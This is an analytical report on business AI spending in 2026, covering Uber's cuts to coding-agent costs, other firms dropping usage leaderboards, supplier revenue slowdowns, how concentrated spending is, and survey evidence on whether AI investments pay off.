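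Uber also changed which models its agents use by default. A main agent plans and checks the work, while subagents do well-defined parts on a cheaper model, unless the engineer chooses otherwise. If subagents account for half the cost of a $10 task and the cheaper model costs a quarter as much, the task now costs $6.25. For jobs that run automatically, such as checking every pull request for bugs, Uber compares models on its own past code. Changing the model for pull request checks made them more accurate and much cheaper. Mills says Uber has also experimented with open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves.

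Another default limits how much the model reasons before it answers. Suppliers charge for this reasoning as output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Uber found a medium setting good enough for many tasks.

Some of the waste came from instructions for tools that the agent never used. An agent connected to more than 100 internal tools sent 50,000 to 70,000 tokens of instructions with every request. Without caching, 60,000 extra tokens in each of 30 requests would cost $3.60, more than the whole task in the example. Uber's agents now look up a tool's instructions only when they need the tool.

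The last change let engineers see what they were spending, as cloud cost teams had done before. A counter on the screen shows the cost of the session as it runs, and engineers receive alerts when they reach 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending. Another display flags possible waste in past sessions, such as using an expensive model for a simple job. Uber's published sample shows $4,162 of spending and $1,214 of possible savings, or 29%. Medisetty doesn't estimate how much the displays alone saved. QCon San Francisco's *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026), the summary of a talk Medisetty was due to give in November, attributes most of the savings to fewer turns, fewer requests and less text per request.

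### Whether Uber's spending stopped growing

In August, Uber reported that weekly users of its agents had grown sevenfold since February and weekly requests 9.4-fold, while total spending had "relatively stabilized since April". Spending still rose overall between February and August, so these figures don't mean that Uber got nine times as much work for the same money. The summary of the November talk dates the stable period from May instead of April.

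With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests had fallen by almost 34% from its peak, which Mills places in April. That saving alone would have kept Uber's spending flat only if requests had grown by about 52% or less since then (1 / 0.66 = 1.52). Either much of the ninefold growth came before spending levelled off, or Uber saved a lot more by moving work to cheaper models, which the 34% doesn't include.

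Changes in who used the agents may also have lowered the average cost per request. Nearly all of Uber's engineers were already using AI of some kind by April, so many of the new weekly users must have been engineers who had not used agents regularly or employees in other departments. Uber's figure includes both groups. If the new users sent simpler requests, the average would have fallen even without better engineering.

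Uber's spending cap makes it harder to tell what caused the savings. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, quotes Neppalli Naga as writing that costs had fallen "not because we've restricted access" but because Uber had treated efficiency as an engineering problem. Yet Uber introduced the cap in the spring, around the time its spending levelled off. By August it seems to have loosened the rules. Medisetty describes one allowance for all the coding tools an engineer uses directly, and says a manager can increase it.

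Spending was stable but still high. If Uber's monthly bill since April has matched its average for the first four months, it will spend about three times its original budget in 2026. Its supplier's revenue from Uber is no longer growing as rapidly as in early 2026, but the supplier has kept the revenue it had already gained, unless Uber moved that work to another supplier.

Uber's experience is evidence against the idea that use collapses once a company stops rewarding it. Executives went from ranking engineers by their AI use to limiting their spending on it, and use continued to rise. The cost depended on token prices, Uber's choice of models and how much waste its engineers could remove. But Uber still wanted its staff to use AI, so this doesn't show what would happen if the leadership lost interest altogether.

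Other companies' bills have often risen as tokens became cheaper. Rogelberg cites research by the consulting firm Bain, which found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450%. At half the price, 5.5 times as many tokens cost 2.75 times as much.

### Amazon, Meta, AT&T and Microsoft

Several other large companies changed course in 2026. The table combines reports from Angelo, Constantin's *Tokenminimizing* (2026), and Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026).

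| Company | How it had encouraged use | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ranked employees by tokens used | Dropped the leaderboard |
| Meta | Had a leaderboard and counted AI use in performance reviews | Dropped the leaderboard and reportedly restrained spending on Anthropic's and other tools |
| AT&T | – | Limited some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant |
| Microsoft | Gave a coding agent to tens of thousands of engineers | Reportedly cancelled most of its direct Claude Code licences |

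Constantin adds that Walmart was capping employees' use of AI, and Stanciuc reports that the software company Atlassian had begun giving its engineers AI budgets.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on Uber. Most of it comes from unnamed insiders through other news outlets, and it covers new rules but not the bills before and after them. A company can drop a leaderboard without spending any less. Meta's employees would also still have a reason to use AI heavily if it continued to count in their reviews.

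Amazon's leaderboard may have led to a lot of AI use with little value. Futurism, which published Landymore's article, also reported that Amazon employees with quotas for AI use had used it for things other than work. If the leaderboard did have this effect, ending it should have removed some of the low-value use, as the lower target did at the medical-device company.

Microsoft's decision was mainly a change of supplier. Angelo, citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft moved its engineers from Claude Code to a version of its own GitHub Copilot. Anthropic lost direct sales, but the engineers still had a coding agent. Microsoft was also worried about the cost of AI use within the company. Futurism reported that while the company was asking staff to spend less, one employee had spent $28,000 on AI in a month, almost 19 times Uber's monthly cap for one tool.

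### How many companies have cut back

Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reports that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. The figure comes from a survey of 1,500 IT leaders and decision-makers around the world, which Wakefield Research conducted in September 2026 and the software company Cloudera published in October.

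CBINEWS's *AI规模化困局* (2026), which gives a fuller account of the results, reports that the 89% of respondents had limited or redesigned some uses of AI as token consumption rose. A company with 50 uses of AI that redesigned one of them would count, even if it expanded the other 49. The survey also combines limits with redesigns, so it can't show how many companies reduced their use of AI or their spending on it.

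Respondents seem to have agreed easily with statements of this kind, since 98% also said they had scaled back or withdrawn an AI deployment because it failed, made things up or behaved unexpectedly. Such adjustments seem to be an ordinary part of running AI, so a high percentage does not by itself indicate falling demand.

Cloudera also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells software for running AI in different clouds and in a company's own data centres. Of the respondents, 45% had moved AI work elsewhere because costs were higher or less predictable. Moving the work need not reduce a company's use of AI.

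Governance was a more common obstacle than cost in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Tredger (2026), in *Rising token costs and governance force AI adoption strategy rethink*, reports that 75% of the 525 respondents in the region named governance, such as approving data sources and deciding who may see the results, while 45% named the cost of tokens and running models. There, 85% had limited or redesigned some uses of AI.

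In July, EY (2026), which sells AI services, published a survey of at least 500 senior US leaders that found similar concern. Most were reconsidering their approach because of token costs, though they had not necessarily changed it, and many were developing their own software.

Uber would belong among Cloudera's 89%, because it limited what employees could spend and redesigned how its agents work. During the same months, its weekly agent requests grew more than ninefold.

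## What businesses as a whole spent on AI up to late 2026

Uber's spending on coding agents levelled off in spring 2026 while its staff used them more and more. By the autumn, AI spending by businesses as a whole was also growing much more slowly than in the first half of the year, partly because prices had fallen, though it was still at or near a record. Most of the money came from a small group of companies, many of them technology firms.

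### What each source measures

Ramp provides company cards and bill payment, so it can see what more than 85,000 American businesses pay AI suppliers each month. Its lead economist, Kharazian (2026), reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 56.8% of these businesses paid for AI in October, about one percentage point more than in September. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) notes that start-ups and technology firms make up an unusually large share of Ramp's customers. Ramp's data also leave out free tools and AI features inside other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The same article claims that more than half of all businesses pay for AI, but that is true only of Ramp's customers.

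The US Census Bureau's representative survey is a better guide to how far AI has spread. It put the share of businesses using AI at 19.8% in early May, about a third of Ramp's figure, but it doesn't measure spending. Benaich adds that the bureau broadened its question in November 2025. The question had focused on AI used to produce goods or services, so earlier results aren't comparable.

Stripe, which processes online payments, tracks companies that sell AI rather than those that buy it. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) describes weekly data on payments to nearly 20,000 companies worldwide whose main product depends on AI. The index covers all their sales through Stripe, including sales to individuals, but not money they receive by other routes. Each company is capped at 5% of the index, so the two largest suppliers together can make up at most a tenth of it.

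New suppliers raise Stripe's index and failures lower it, because Stripe calculates weekly growth from two ratios, one for companies active in the earlier week and one for companies active in the later week. Suppose that company A's payments rise from $100 to $110, company B receives $20 in the first week and then closes, and company C is new and receives $15 in the second week. The first ratio is 110/120, or 0.92, because B counts as zero in the second week. The second is 125/100, or 1.25, because C counts as zero in the first. Stripe multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, which gives growth of 7%.

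Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* estimates that business spending on AI across the whole market reached $177 billion by September 2026, compared with $33 billion in 2025 and $1.7 billion in 2023. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe the market is growing fast.

Menlo's figure also looks too high given the suppliers' revenue. Menlo attributes 69% of the $177 billion, or about $122 billion, to the leading AI developers. But Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September was only about $35 billion, based on customer figures that Sacra took from its filing, and OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion. The gap nearly disappears if Menlo used annualised revenue for Anthropic too, so the $177 billion is probably September's spending expressed as an annual rate, rather than a year's actual spending. If the earlier $33 billion was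 a full year's total, Menlo has overstated the increase, because a fast-growing market ends the year at an annual rate well above that year's total. That could explain why Menlo found growth speeding up, from 3.9-fold to 5.4-fold, while the other sources found it slowing.

Anthropic's revenue is the most reliable of these figures, because the company had to report it to regulators before listing its shares in November. Its 2026 quarterly accounts are unaudited, however. OpenAI is still private, and outsiders know its revenue mostly from leaks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates annualised revenue. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that the company combines income from current subscriptions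 with a projection of a year's usage. OpenAI's revenue also includes advertising.

### How much growth slowed

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to a filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the revenue added each quarter fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Third-quarter revenue was still 12 times what it had been a year earlier.

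OpenAI's revenue growth slowed later. Landymore, citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes that revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, but that annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months before and 20% below the company's target. Insiders blamed the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model and said customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI told Forlini that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, which doesn't contradict the report because the doubling came before the two flat months.

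Ramp's customers barely increased their spending on tokens in August and September, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI交易裂缝扩大* (2026). In October their total AI spending rose 1.65% to a new peak. The Stripe AI Index grew at an annual rate of about 80% in the 13 weeks to 8 November, down from 140% a few months earlier.

The slowdown in Stripe's index looks milder over a longer period. The index grew 103% over 52 weeks, and at an annual rate of 108% over the last 26. These figures imply that AI suppliers' sales grew at about 98% a year last winter and spring, 140% in the summer and 80% in the autumn. The autumn slowdown is therefore partly a return from an unusually strong summer.

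These growth rates are easier to compare when converted to monthly ones:

| Measure | Growth as published | Equivalent per month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 144% in a quarter | 35% |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 47% in a quarter | 14% |
| Stripe AI Index, a few months before November | 140% a year | 7.6% |
| Stripe AI Index, 13 weeks to 8 November | 80% a year | 5.0% |
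| AI spending by Ramp's customers, October | 1.65% in a month | 1.65% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, October and November | Roughly flat over two months | About 0% |

The differences are still large, partly because quarterly totals respond slowly to a change in growth. Suppose a company sells $60 million, $80 million and $100 million in the three months of one quarter, then $100 million in every month of the next. Its quarterly revenue rises from $240 million to $300 million, or 25%, although monthly sales have stopped growing. Anthropic's 47% includes much of the growth from May and June. SaaStr calculates that Anthropic's monthly revenue grew by only about 3% to 4% in August and September.

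The sources also cover different customers. Ramp's customers spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October than in September. Yet Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October, about 18% above the third-quarter rate. If both figures are right, most of Anthropic's recent growth came from customers outside Ramp's data, such as foreign companies and large corporations that don't use Ramp. Sacra may also have calculated the annual rate differently.

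Customers can move between suppliers without changing their total spending. Anthropic's growth slowed in the same quarter that OpenAI's revenue rose by half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed part of Anthropic's slowdown to users' dislike of several Claude models and to stronger competition, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. OpenAI's lack of growth in the autumn could also reflect customers choosing Anthropic or Google rather than losing interest in AI.

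### Prices fell while use rose

When prices fall, AI use can grow much faster than spending. Kharazian reports that the average price Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21% in a month, while their total AI spending rose by 1.65%. If their spending on tokens grew at the same rate as the total, they used about 29% more tokens in October than in September (1.0165 / 0.79 = 1.29).

Prices had started falling months before. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) used Ramp's data and found that the effective price per token fell 41% between March and September. A supplier whose prices fell that much would need to sell 69% more tokens to keep its revenue the same.

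Companies can lower the average price they pay by switching to cheaper models, even if no supplier cuts its prices. A company that buys half its tokens at $5 per million and half at $1 pays $3 on average. If it moves half of the expensive work to the cheaper model, the average falls to $2. But switching probably doesn't explain most of October's drop, because the most advanced models' share of spending on Ramp rose slightly, from 67.7% to 69.5%.

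Phillips notes in *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026) that no single price covers all AI use, but several indexes show large declines. One, from the data company Ornn, tracks what Anthropic's customers actually pay. According to Wallstreetcn, it fell from more than $1.70 in mid-September to $0.83 in October, presumably per million tokens. The equivalent for OpenAI was $0.45. OpenAI had cut the prices of two of its models by up to 80% in late July, within days of a rival release by the Chinese developer Moonshot. Kharazian argues in *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026) that cheaper and more efficient models are pushing AI spending down.

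The $600 million that Anthropic estimates it lost to lower prices in the third quarter includes both price cuts on new models and "contractual discounts" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without these reductions, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had used Claude just as much at the higher prices. Revenue rose by $1.4 billion less in the third quarter than in the second, so the $600 million accounts for about two-fifths of the difference.

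The effect of cheaper AI could be larger than the $600 million. SaaStr reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If part of that saving comes from using fewer tokens rather than from a lower price per token, the $600 million may not include that part.

Summer holidays were probably a smaller factor. The $1.4 billion gap was about 8% of the quarter's revenue. SaaStr compares it with the December holidays, when AI spending dropped by around 20% for two weeks. A drop of that size would reduce a supplier's quarterly revenue by only 3%.

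Like cloud suppliers, Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending, in its case over several years (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Its revenue under contract rose from $10.8 billion in June to the $13.8 billion in its later filing. Some of the lost $600 million may be discounts that Anthropic gave to make demand more certain.

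Customers have increased their use of cheap models fastest. According to Wallstreetcn, Goldman Sachs estimates that total demand for tokens has grown about 18-fold since December 2025, but demand for the most profitable advanced models has grown half as fast. Menlo finds that open-source models, which are free to download, account for 19% of use but 4% of spending.

### A small group of firms spends most of the money

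Ramp finds that 1% of the businesses it tracks, roughly 850 companies, account for 80% of its customers' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian describes most of them as venture-backed technology, finance and technical services firms. The table shows monthly AI spending per employee at the typical firm in the top 1%, at firms in the top 10%, and at the median firm on Ramp. The first row comes from Dina (2026), *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*, and the August figure for the top 1% is calculated from the growth that SaaStr gives.

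| Month in 2026 | Top 1% | Top 10% | Median firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in June | $7,500 | – | $11.38 |
| July | $9,873 | – | – |
| August | About $8,570 | $740 | – |
| September | $9,568 | $813 | $15.70 |
| October | $10,200 | $801 | $16.32 |

Ramp revises its figures for earlier months, so small changes between rows mean little. It also warns that the figure for the top 1% is volatile because the group is small. Firms can enter and leave the group each month, so the figure doesn't track a fixed set of companies.

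Kharazian calls growth in AI spending at the median firm sluggish, although it has been 43% since the figures published in June, compared with 36% in the top 1%. In dollars, the median firm added about $5 per employee a month, while the typical firm in the top 1% added $2,700. A company with 100 employees pays about $1,600 a month at the median rate and about $1 million at the top 1% rate.

The suppliers therefore depend far more on keeping their heaviest users than on AI reaching more companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose 20% of their revenue from Ramp's customers either if every business outside the top 1% stopped paying or if the top 1% cut their spending by a quarter. The drop of about 13% between July and August and the full recovery by October indicate how quickly the heaviest users' spending can change.

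Spending is uneven within companies too. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, though they had spent more in the summer. SaaStr, citing Anthropic's filing, reports that users of Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations, cost their employers less than $75 a month on average if they did not use Claude Code. The top 5% of those who did use Claude Code cost about 20 times as much.

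Customer support is the clearest sign of spending outside engineering. Its share of classified spending on Ramp rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian thinks chatbots that answer customers may explain the increase. But cheaper, faster models often suit this work, so it may bring in less revenue than coding even if it uses many tokens.

Anthropic's own customer figures show similar concentration. About 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. They supplied 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. About 1,900 of them brought in more than $1 million, and about 250 brought in more than $10 million. Roughly 40 million smaller customers supplied the remaining 26%, about the same share as the five largest customers supplied in the first nine months of 2026.

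Such percentages depend heavily on who counts as a customer. According to Wallstreetcn, the data company YipitData estimates that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier. By Anthropic's count, 0.03% of customers provide 74% of its revenue. YipitData must be counting a much narrower group of customers, probably one that leaves out most individuals.

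Anthropic has become less dependent on its largest customers. In 2025 two unnamed customers each provided 12% of its revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, or about $550 million, according to QbitAI's *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), which cites Reuters. No customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026. Some investors guessed that the two were the coding products Cursor and GitHub Copilot. If they were right, thousands of companies may have used Anthropic's models through those two accounts, and final demand was less concentrated than Anthropic's customer list. That demand would have been no more secure for Anthropic, because both products also offer rival models.

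### Where the money comes from

Menlo estimates that new budgets funded 55% of the increase in AI spending over the past year, or about $79 billion of $144 billion. The other 45% came from existing budgets for software and staff. Menlo presents this split as good news because it sees AI as enlarging the market instead of taking sales from other software suppliers.

AI spending from new budgets may be easier to cut, however, than spending that replaced other software. A company that cancelled other software to pay for AI has to buy a replacement if it drops AI, while one that created a new budget can close it and return to its old level of spending. The history of ERP software suggests that this difference matters less once staff have built their work around AI, but $79 billion is a lot of spending for finance departments to reconsider.

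Menlo's split doesn't separate trials from permanent use, and the payment data can't either, since an invoice for a trial looks like any other. A bill of $16 per employee could come from a small trial or from a few employees with permanent subscriptions. Spending of $10,200 per employee a month is much too high for an ordinary trial, although a start-up may be experimenting with its whole business.

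Investors fund much of the heaviest spending on AI. Companies backed by venture capital spend $76 per employee a month on AI, more than ten times as much as companies owned by private equity firms, according to Wallstreetcn's account of Ramp's data. The same investor can also fund both an AI supplier and its customer. The investment firm Coatue helped lead a $2.3 billion funding round for Cursor's parent company in November 2025 and a $30 billion round for Anthropic three months later. Cursor buys tokens from Anthropic, so some of Coatue's investment in Cursor's parent company probably became revenue for Anthropic.

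If venture funding collapses, as it did for internet start-ups after 2000, AI suppliers could lose some of their best customers even if boards' views of AI stay the same.

### What the pattern suggests about mandates

Companies owned by private equity firms spend less than a tenth as much on AI per employee as venture-backed companies, even though their owners usually appoint the board and can replace the chief executive quickly. This suggests that pressure from boards is not the main cause of AI spending, but does not prove it, because private equity firms own many businesses outside technology, where AI may be less useful.

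The St. Louis Fed finds that whether a company pays for AI depends much more on its industry than on its size. Information companies, which include software firms, are the most likely to pay, followed closely by finance and insurance companies. Construction companies, hotels and restaurants are the least likely. Boards everywhere have heard the same warnings about falling behind, so the gap probably has more to do with how much work AI can do in each industry than with those warnings.

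Many companies also seem able to satisfy their boards without spending much. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee, less than the $20 price of a Claude team seat. Even Microsoft 365 Copilot, at typical discounts, would bring in only about 4% to 5% of Menlo's estimate for the market.

However, Ramp's median firm is a poor proxy for the large companies in the surveys of chief executives. A corporation with 50,000 employees and an AI mandate may contract directly with a supplier and never appear in Ramp's data. Some of Anthropic's 1,900 customers spending more than $1 million must be such companies. Board pressure could account for much of their spending, but no public source separates it from the spending of software firms that would have bought the same tokens without pressure.

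Technology companies also faced internal pressure to use AI. SaaStr notes that the kinds of firms common among Ramp's customers also led the race to use more tokens in the spring. The end of leaderboards and the new spending caps may have contributed to the August drop among the top 1% by removing padded use, but price cuts and holidays came at about the same time. By October the group was spending more than it had in July, despite lower prices, so padding can't have accounted for most of its spending.

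Most AI use still depends on employees choosing to start it. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, compares Ramp customers' token use by day of the week. If use were spread evenly, 14.3% of tokens would fall on a Sunday. The actual share was 9.8% in late 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for ordinary card payments. Menlo reports that agents generate 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a platform popular with developers, but an agent can use millions of tokens because an engineer asked it to fix a bug. Companies could therefore reduce much of this use by changing what they ask of their staff, without dismantling an automated process.

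## Whether firms earned a return, and whether that decides renewal

In surveys from late 2025 and 2026, most companies could not point to a clear financial gain from AI, yet most planned to spend more on it. Companies that can easily reduce their use of AI would presumably do so if it didn't pay, but the surveys show little sign of such cuts.

### What executives report

McKinsey, a consultancy that sells AI services, surveyed 1,719 people of all ranks in 97 countries in May and June 2026 (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Gartner surveyed 2,002 chief information officers and other technology executives between May and July (Gibson, 2026, *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI*). PwC (2026) surveyed 4,454 chief executives in late 2025. At about the same time, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United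 States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | Higher revenue or lower costs from AI in the past year | 44% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Any contribution to earnings before interest and tax | 37% |
| Gibson (Gartner's survey) | "Significant or transformational value" so far | 13% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any effect on sales per employee in the past three years | 11% |
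| Tinkoff and colleagues | At least 5% of earnings, and a "significant" effect | 6% |

These shares differ so much mainly because the questions set different standards. PwC's 44% includes every chief executive who reported higher revenue, lower costs or both, while the other 56% reported neither. According to Tech.co's *Study*, 30% reported higher revenue and 26% lower costs, and according to PwC (2026), 12% reported both. A chief executive whose company had saved a few thousand dollars could truthfully report lower costs and be counted in the 44%.

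Yotzov and colleagues have the most trustworthy sample. Central banks helped to recruit most of the executives, who received no payment and had no AI services to sell. Across all the firms, 11% noticed an effect, but only 69% used AI. If the non-users all reported no effect, about 16% of users noticed one. To estimate the average effect, the researchers counted a small change as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, which gave a productivity gain of 0.29% over three years. With that gain, a company with $10 million in sales and a constant workforce would have sold $29,000 more. The survey ended in January 2026, before much of that year's growth in coding agents, but there is no sign of a sudden improvement in McKinsey's later survey, where the 37% and 6% were both about the same as in 2025.

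In May and June, PwC (2026) resurveyed 351 chief executives from its earlier survey. The overall results had barely changed, but 51% of the executives gave a different answer from about eight months earlier on whether AI had a positive effect, a negative effect or none. Returns may really change that quickly. But many chief executives may be guessing, in which case their answers are a poor basis for deciding whether to renew a contract.

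### Why saved time may not become profit

People are much more positive about their own work. In McKinsey's survey, 80% said AI had made them more productive. But if 100 employees who each cost $80,000 a year save 5% of their time, the $400,000 worth of time saved doesn't change profit unless the company sells more or employs fewer people. Only 14% of McKinsey's respondents at organisations using AI said it had helped to reduce the workforce over the past year.

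Finance executives report a similar gap. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 of them at American firms in the winter of 2025–2026. The researchers asked how much AI had raised output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. They then used the revenue and employment answers to calculate the implied productivity gain.

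| Average gain from AI | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects a delay, because better work takes time to bring in revenue. The gain that executives reported for 2025 equals the one their revenue forecasts imply for 2026, which fits this explanation. But both figures for 2026 are forecasts, and executives who overestimate what AI has done for productivity could also overestimate next year's sales.

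The implied gains were most closely linked to developing new products and reaching customers, not to cutting costs. A board that judges AI only by how many jobs it cuts could therefore miss much of the benefit.

### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

The best-known figure on AI returns comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by Challapally, Pease and colleagues at NANDA, a research project at MIT. They wrote that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, and that only 5% of pilots integrated into a company's work were producing large gains. They reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences.

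The 5% refers to AI tools built for a particular task. According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 80% that never ran a pilot can't have had one fail, and the success rate among those that did was 25%. The headline figure also excludes general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which 40% of organisations had introduced successfully.

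Critics have other reasons to reject the figure. The researchers relied on interviews, not company accounts, and they counted a lasting gain in productivity as a success even without a measured effect on profit. If the percentages describe the 52 organisations interviewed, 5% is two or three of them. The researchers also looked for a return about six months after the pilot, whereas companies that installed ERP software in the 1990s waited 31 months on average for benefits to begin. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommended systems of that kind.

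A success rate of 25% would be close to what Gartner has found. Its survey of technology executives put the chance that an AI use case succeeds at one in five. Gartner (2026) also surveyed 782 IT infrastructure managers in late 2025 and found that 28% of their AI uses fully met expectations for return, 20% failed outright, and the other 52% fell in between. So it is reasonable to say that most AI projects disappoint, but not that 95% are worthless.

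### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers a reason for low early returns. A company that adopts a broad new technology has to redesign procedures, retrain staff and reorganise its data. This work has lasting value, but accountants mostly record it as an ordinary expense and statisticians don't count it as output. Productivity therefore looks too low while the company is investing. Later, the company benefits from its new procedures, but nobody counts them among its inputs, so productivity looks too high. On a graph, measured productivity falls and then rises by more, forming a J.

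A hypothetical company has 100 employees who produce $10 million of services a year. In the first year, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the company's work around AI. Five continue the redesign in the second year, and in the third all 100 serve customers using the new procedures.

| Year | Value of redesign work | Services sold | Measured productivity, compared with the start | True productivity, compared with the start |
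|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.0 million | $9.0 million | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | $0.5 million | $9.5 million | −5% | 0% |
| 3 | – | $10.4 million | +4% | +1% |

True productivity doesn't fall in the first two years, because the employees are also producing the redesign. In the third year, the company has $1.5 million of new procedures. If investors expect a 10% return on that money and the procedures lose 10% of their value each year, the procedures cost $300,000 a year, which leaves a true gain of $100,000. As with ERP, an early review would show only losses. The company needs almost four years of higher sales to recover the $1.5 million.

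When Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted hidden investment of this kind related to computer hardware and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figures showed.

The evidence on AI fits the J-curve only loosely so far. Executives in the Yotzov and Baslandze surveys report small gains on average, not the initial fall the J-curve predicts. Many companies may have invested too little to cause one, and those that have only bought licences have no hidden investment that could pay off later. In the McKinsey survey, nearly three-quarters of the "high performers", the 6% with the largest returns, had fundamentally redesigned how they work because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

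An upturn has to raise productivity above its starting point. In the example, productivity would return to that point in the third year even if the new procedures were useless, because everyone is serving customers again. If companies finish redesigning their work and productivity only recovers, the investment has failed. If companies that redesigned their work early are not pulling ahead of similar companies that started later, that would also show that no upturn is coming.

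Another test is whether executives' forecasts come true. Those in the Baslandze survey expect AI to raise revenue per employee by 1.8% in 2026. If they report 0.6% again at the end of the year and move the 1.8% to 2027, the delay will start to look like an excuse. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had. Yotzov and colleagues, however, found that the executives they surveyed had predicted their own companies' sales and employment quite accurately. Those executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years, almost five times the gain they reported for the previous three.

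### Gains outside the technology sector

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the asset manager Apollo, argues that gains from AI have not appeared outside the technology sector. Part of that sector's profit comes from selling AI to companies in other sectors, which have little financial reason to keep buying it if they gain nothing.

Executives in other industries do report small gains. Baslandze and colleagues calculate that AI raised revenue per employee by about 0.8% in finance in 2025 and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. In Britain, Yotzov and colleagues found a positive average effect in every industry. The largest was 0.8% over three years, in information and communications. A manufacturer with $100 million in sales would gain $400,000 from a 0.4% increase. Sales often change by several per cent a year for other reasons, so an economist studying company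 accounts could easily miss a gain that small. Slok may therefore be right that the gains aren't visible, even if they exist.

Studies comparing companies don't settle whether AI has earned them a return. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* examines large American companies from 2016 to 2025 and finds that revenue per employee was not consistently higher at those using AI more deeply. Outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may have been keener to adopt AI, which would hide a benefit. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) finds that companies using AI more broadly tend to perform better, but successful companies may find it easier to introduce AI.

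### Whether poor returns stop the spending

Most executives do not plan to cut spending, even though returns have been weak. Teneo, a firm that advises CEOs, surveyed CEOs in late 2025 and found that 68% planned to spend more on AI in 2026, although fewer than half of their current AI projects had returned more than they cost. *AI is key to growth, but CEOs struggle to demonstrate financial returns* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 44% of the 203 CEOs and other executives surveyed by Gartner had difficulty showing stakeholders a financial return. Yet 75% planned to invest more in technology, which includes more than AI, according to *Gartner：多数CEO难量化AI回报，但近四分之三仍决定继续加大技术投入* (凤凰网, 2026).

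Department heads also planned to spend more. According to TechInformed, 85% of those in a Gartner survey planned to increase AI spending in 2026. The survey covered 1,303 people at organisations with at least $50 million in revenue. About 11% of the organisations couldn't see what their departments were spending on AI, so they couldn't calculate a return.

Companies' spending plans were a poor guide to what they later spent on blockchain. But AI suppliers' revenue rose steeply in 2026, so companies as a whole carried out their AI plans, even if some didn't.

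Returns do seem to affect how much companies plan to spend on AI. In the McKinsey survey, more than half of the high performers expected to raise their AI investment by at least 10% over the next year, compared with 36% of the others. Only 92 companies were high performers, and some may have large returns because they had already invested heavily. Still, more than a third of the companies without large returns planned an increase that large, so companies don't need a large return to plan one.

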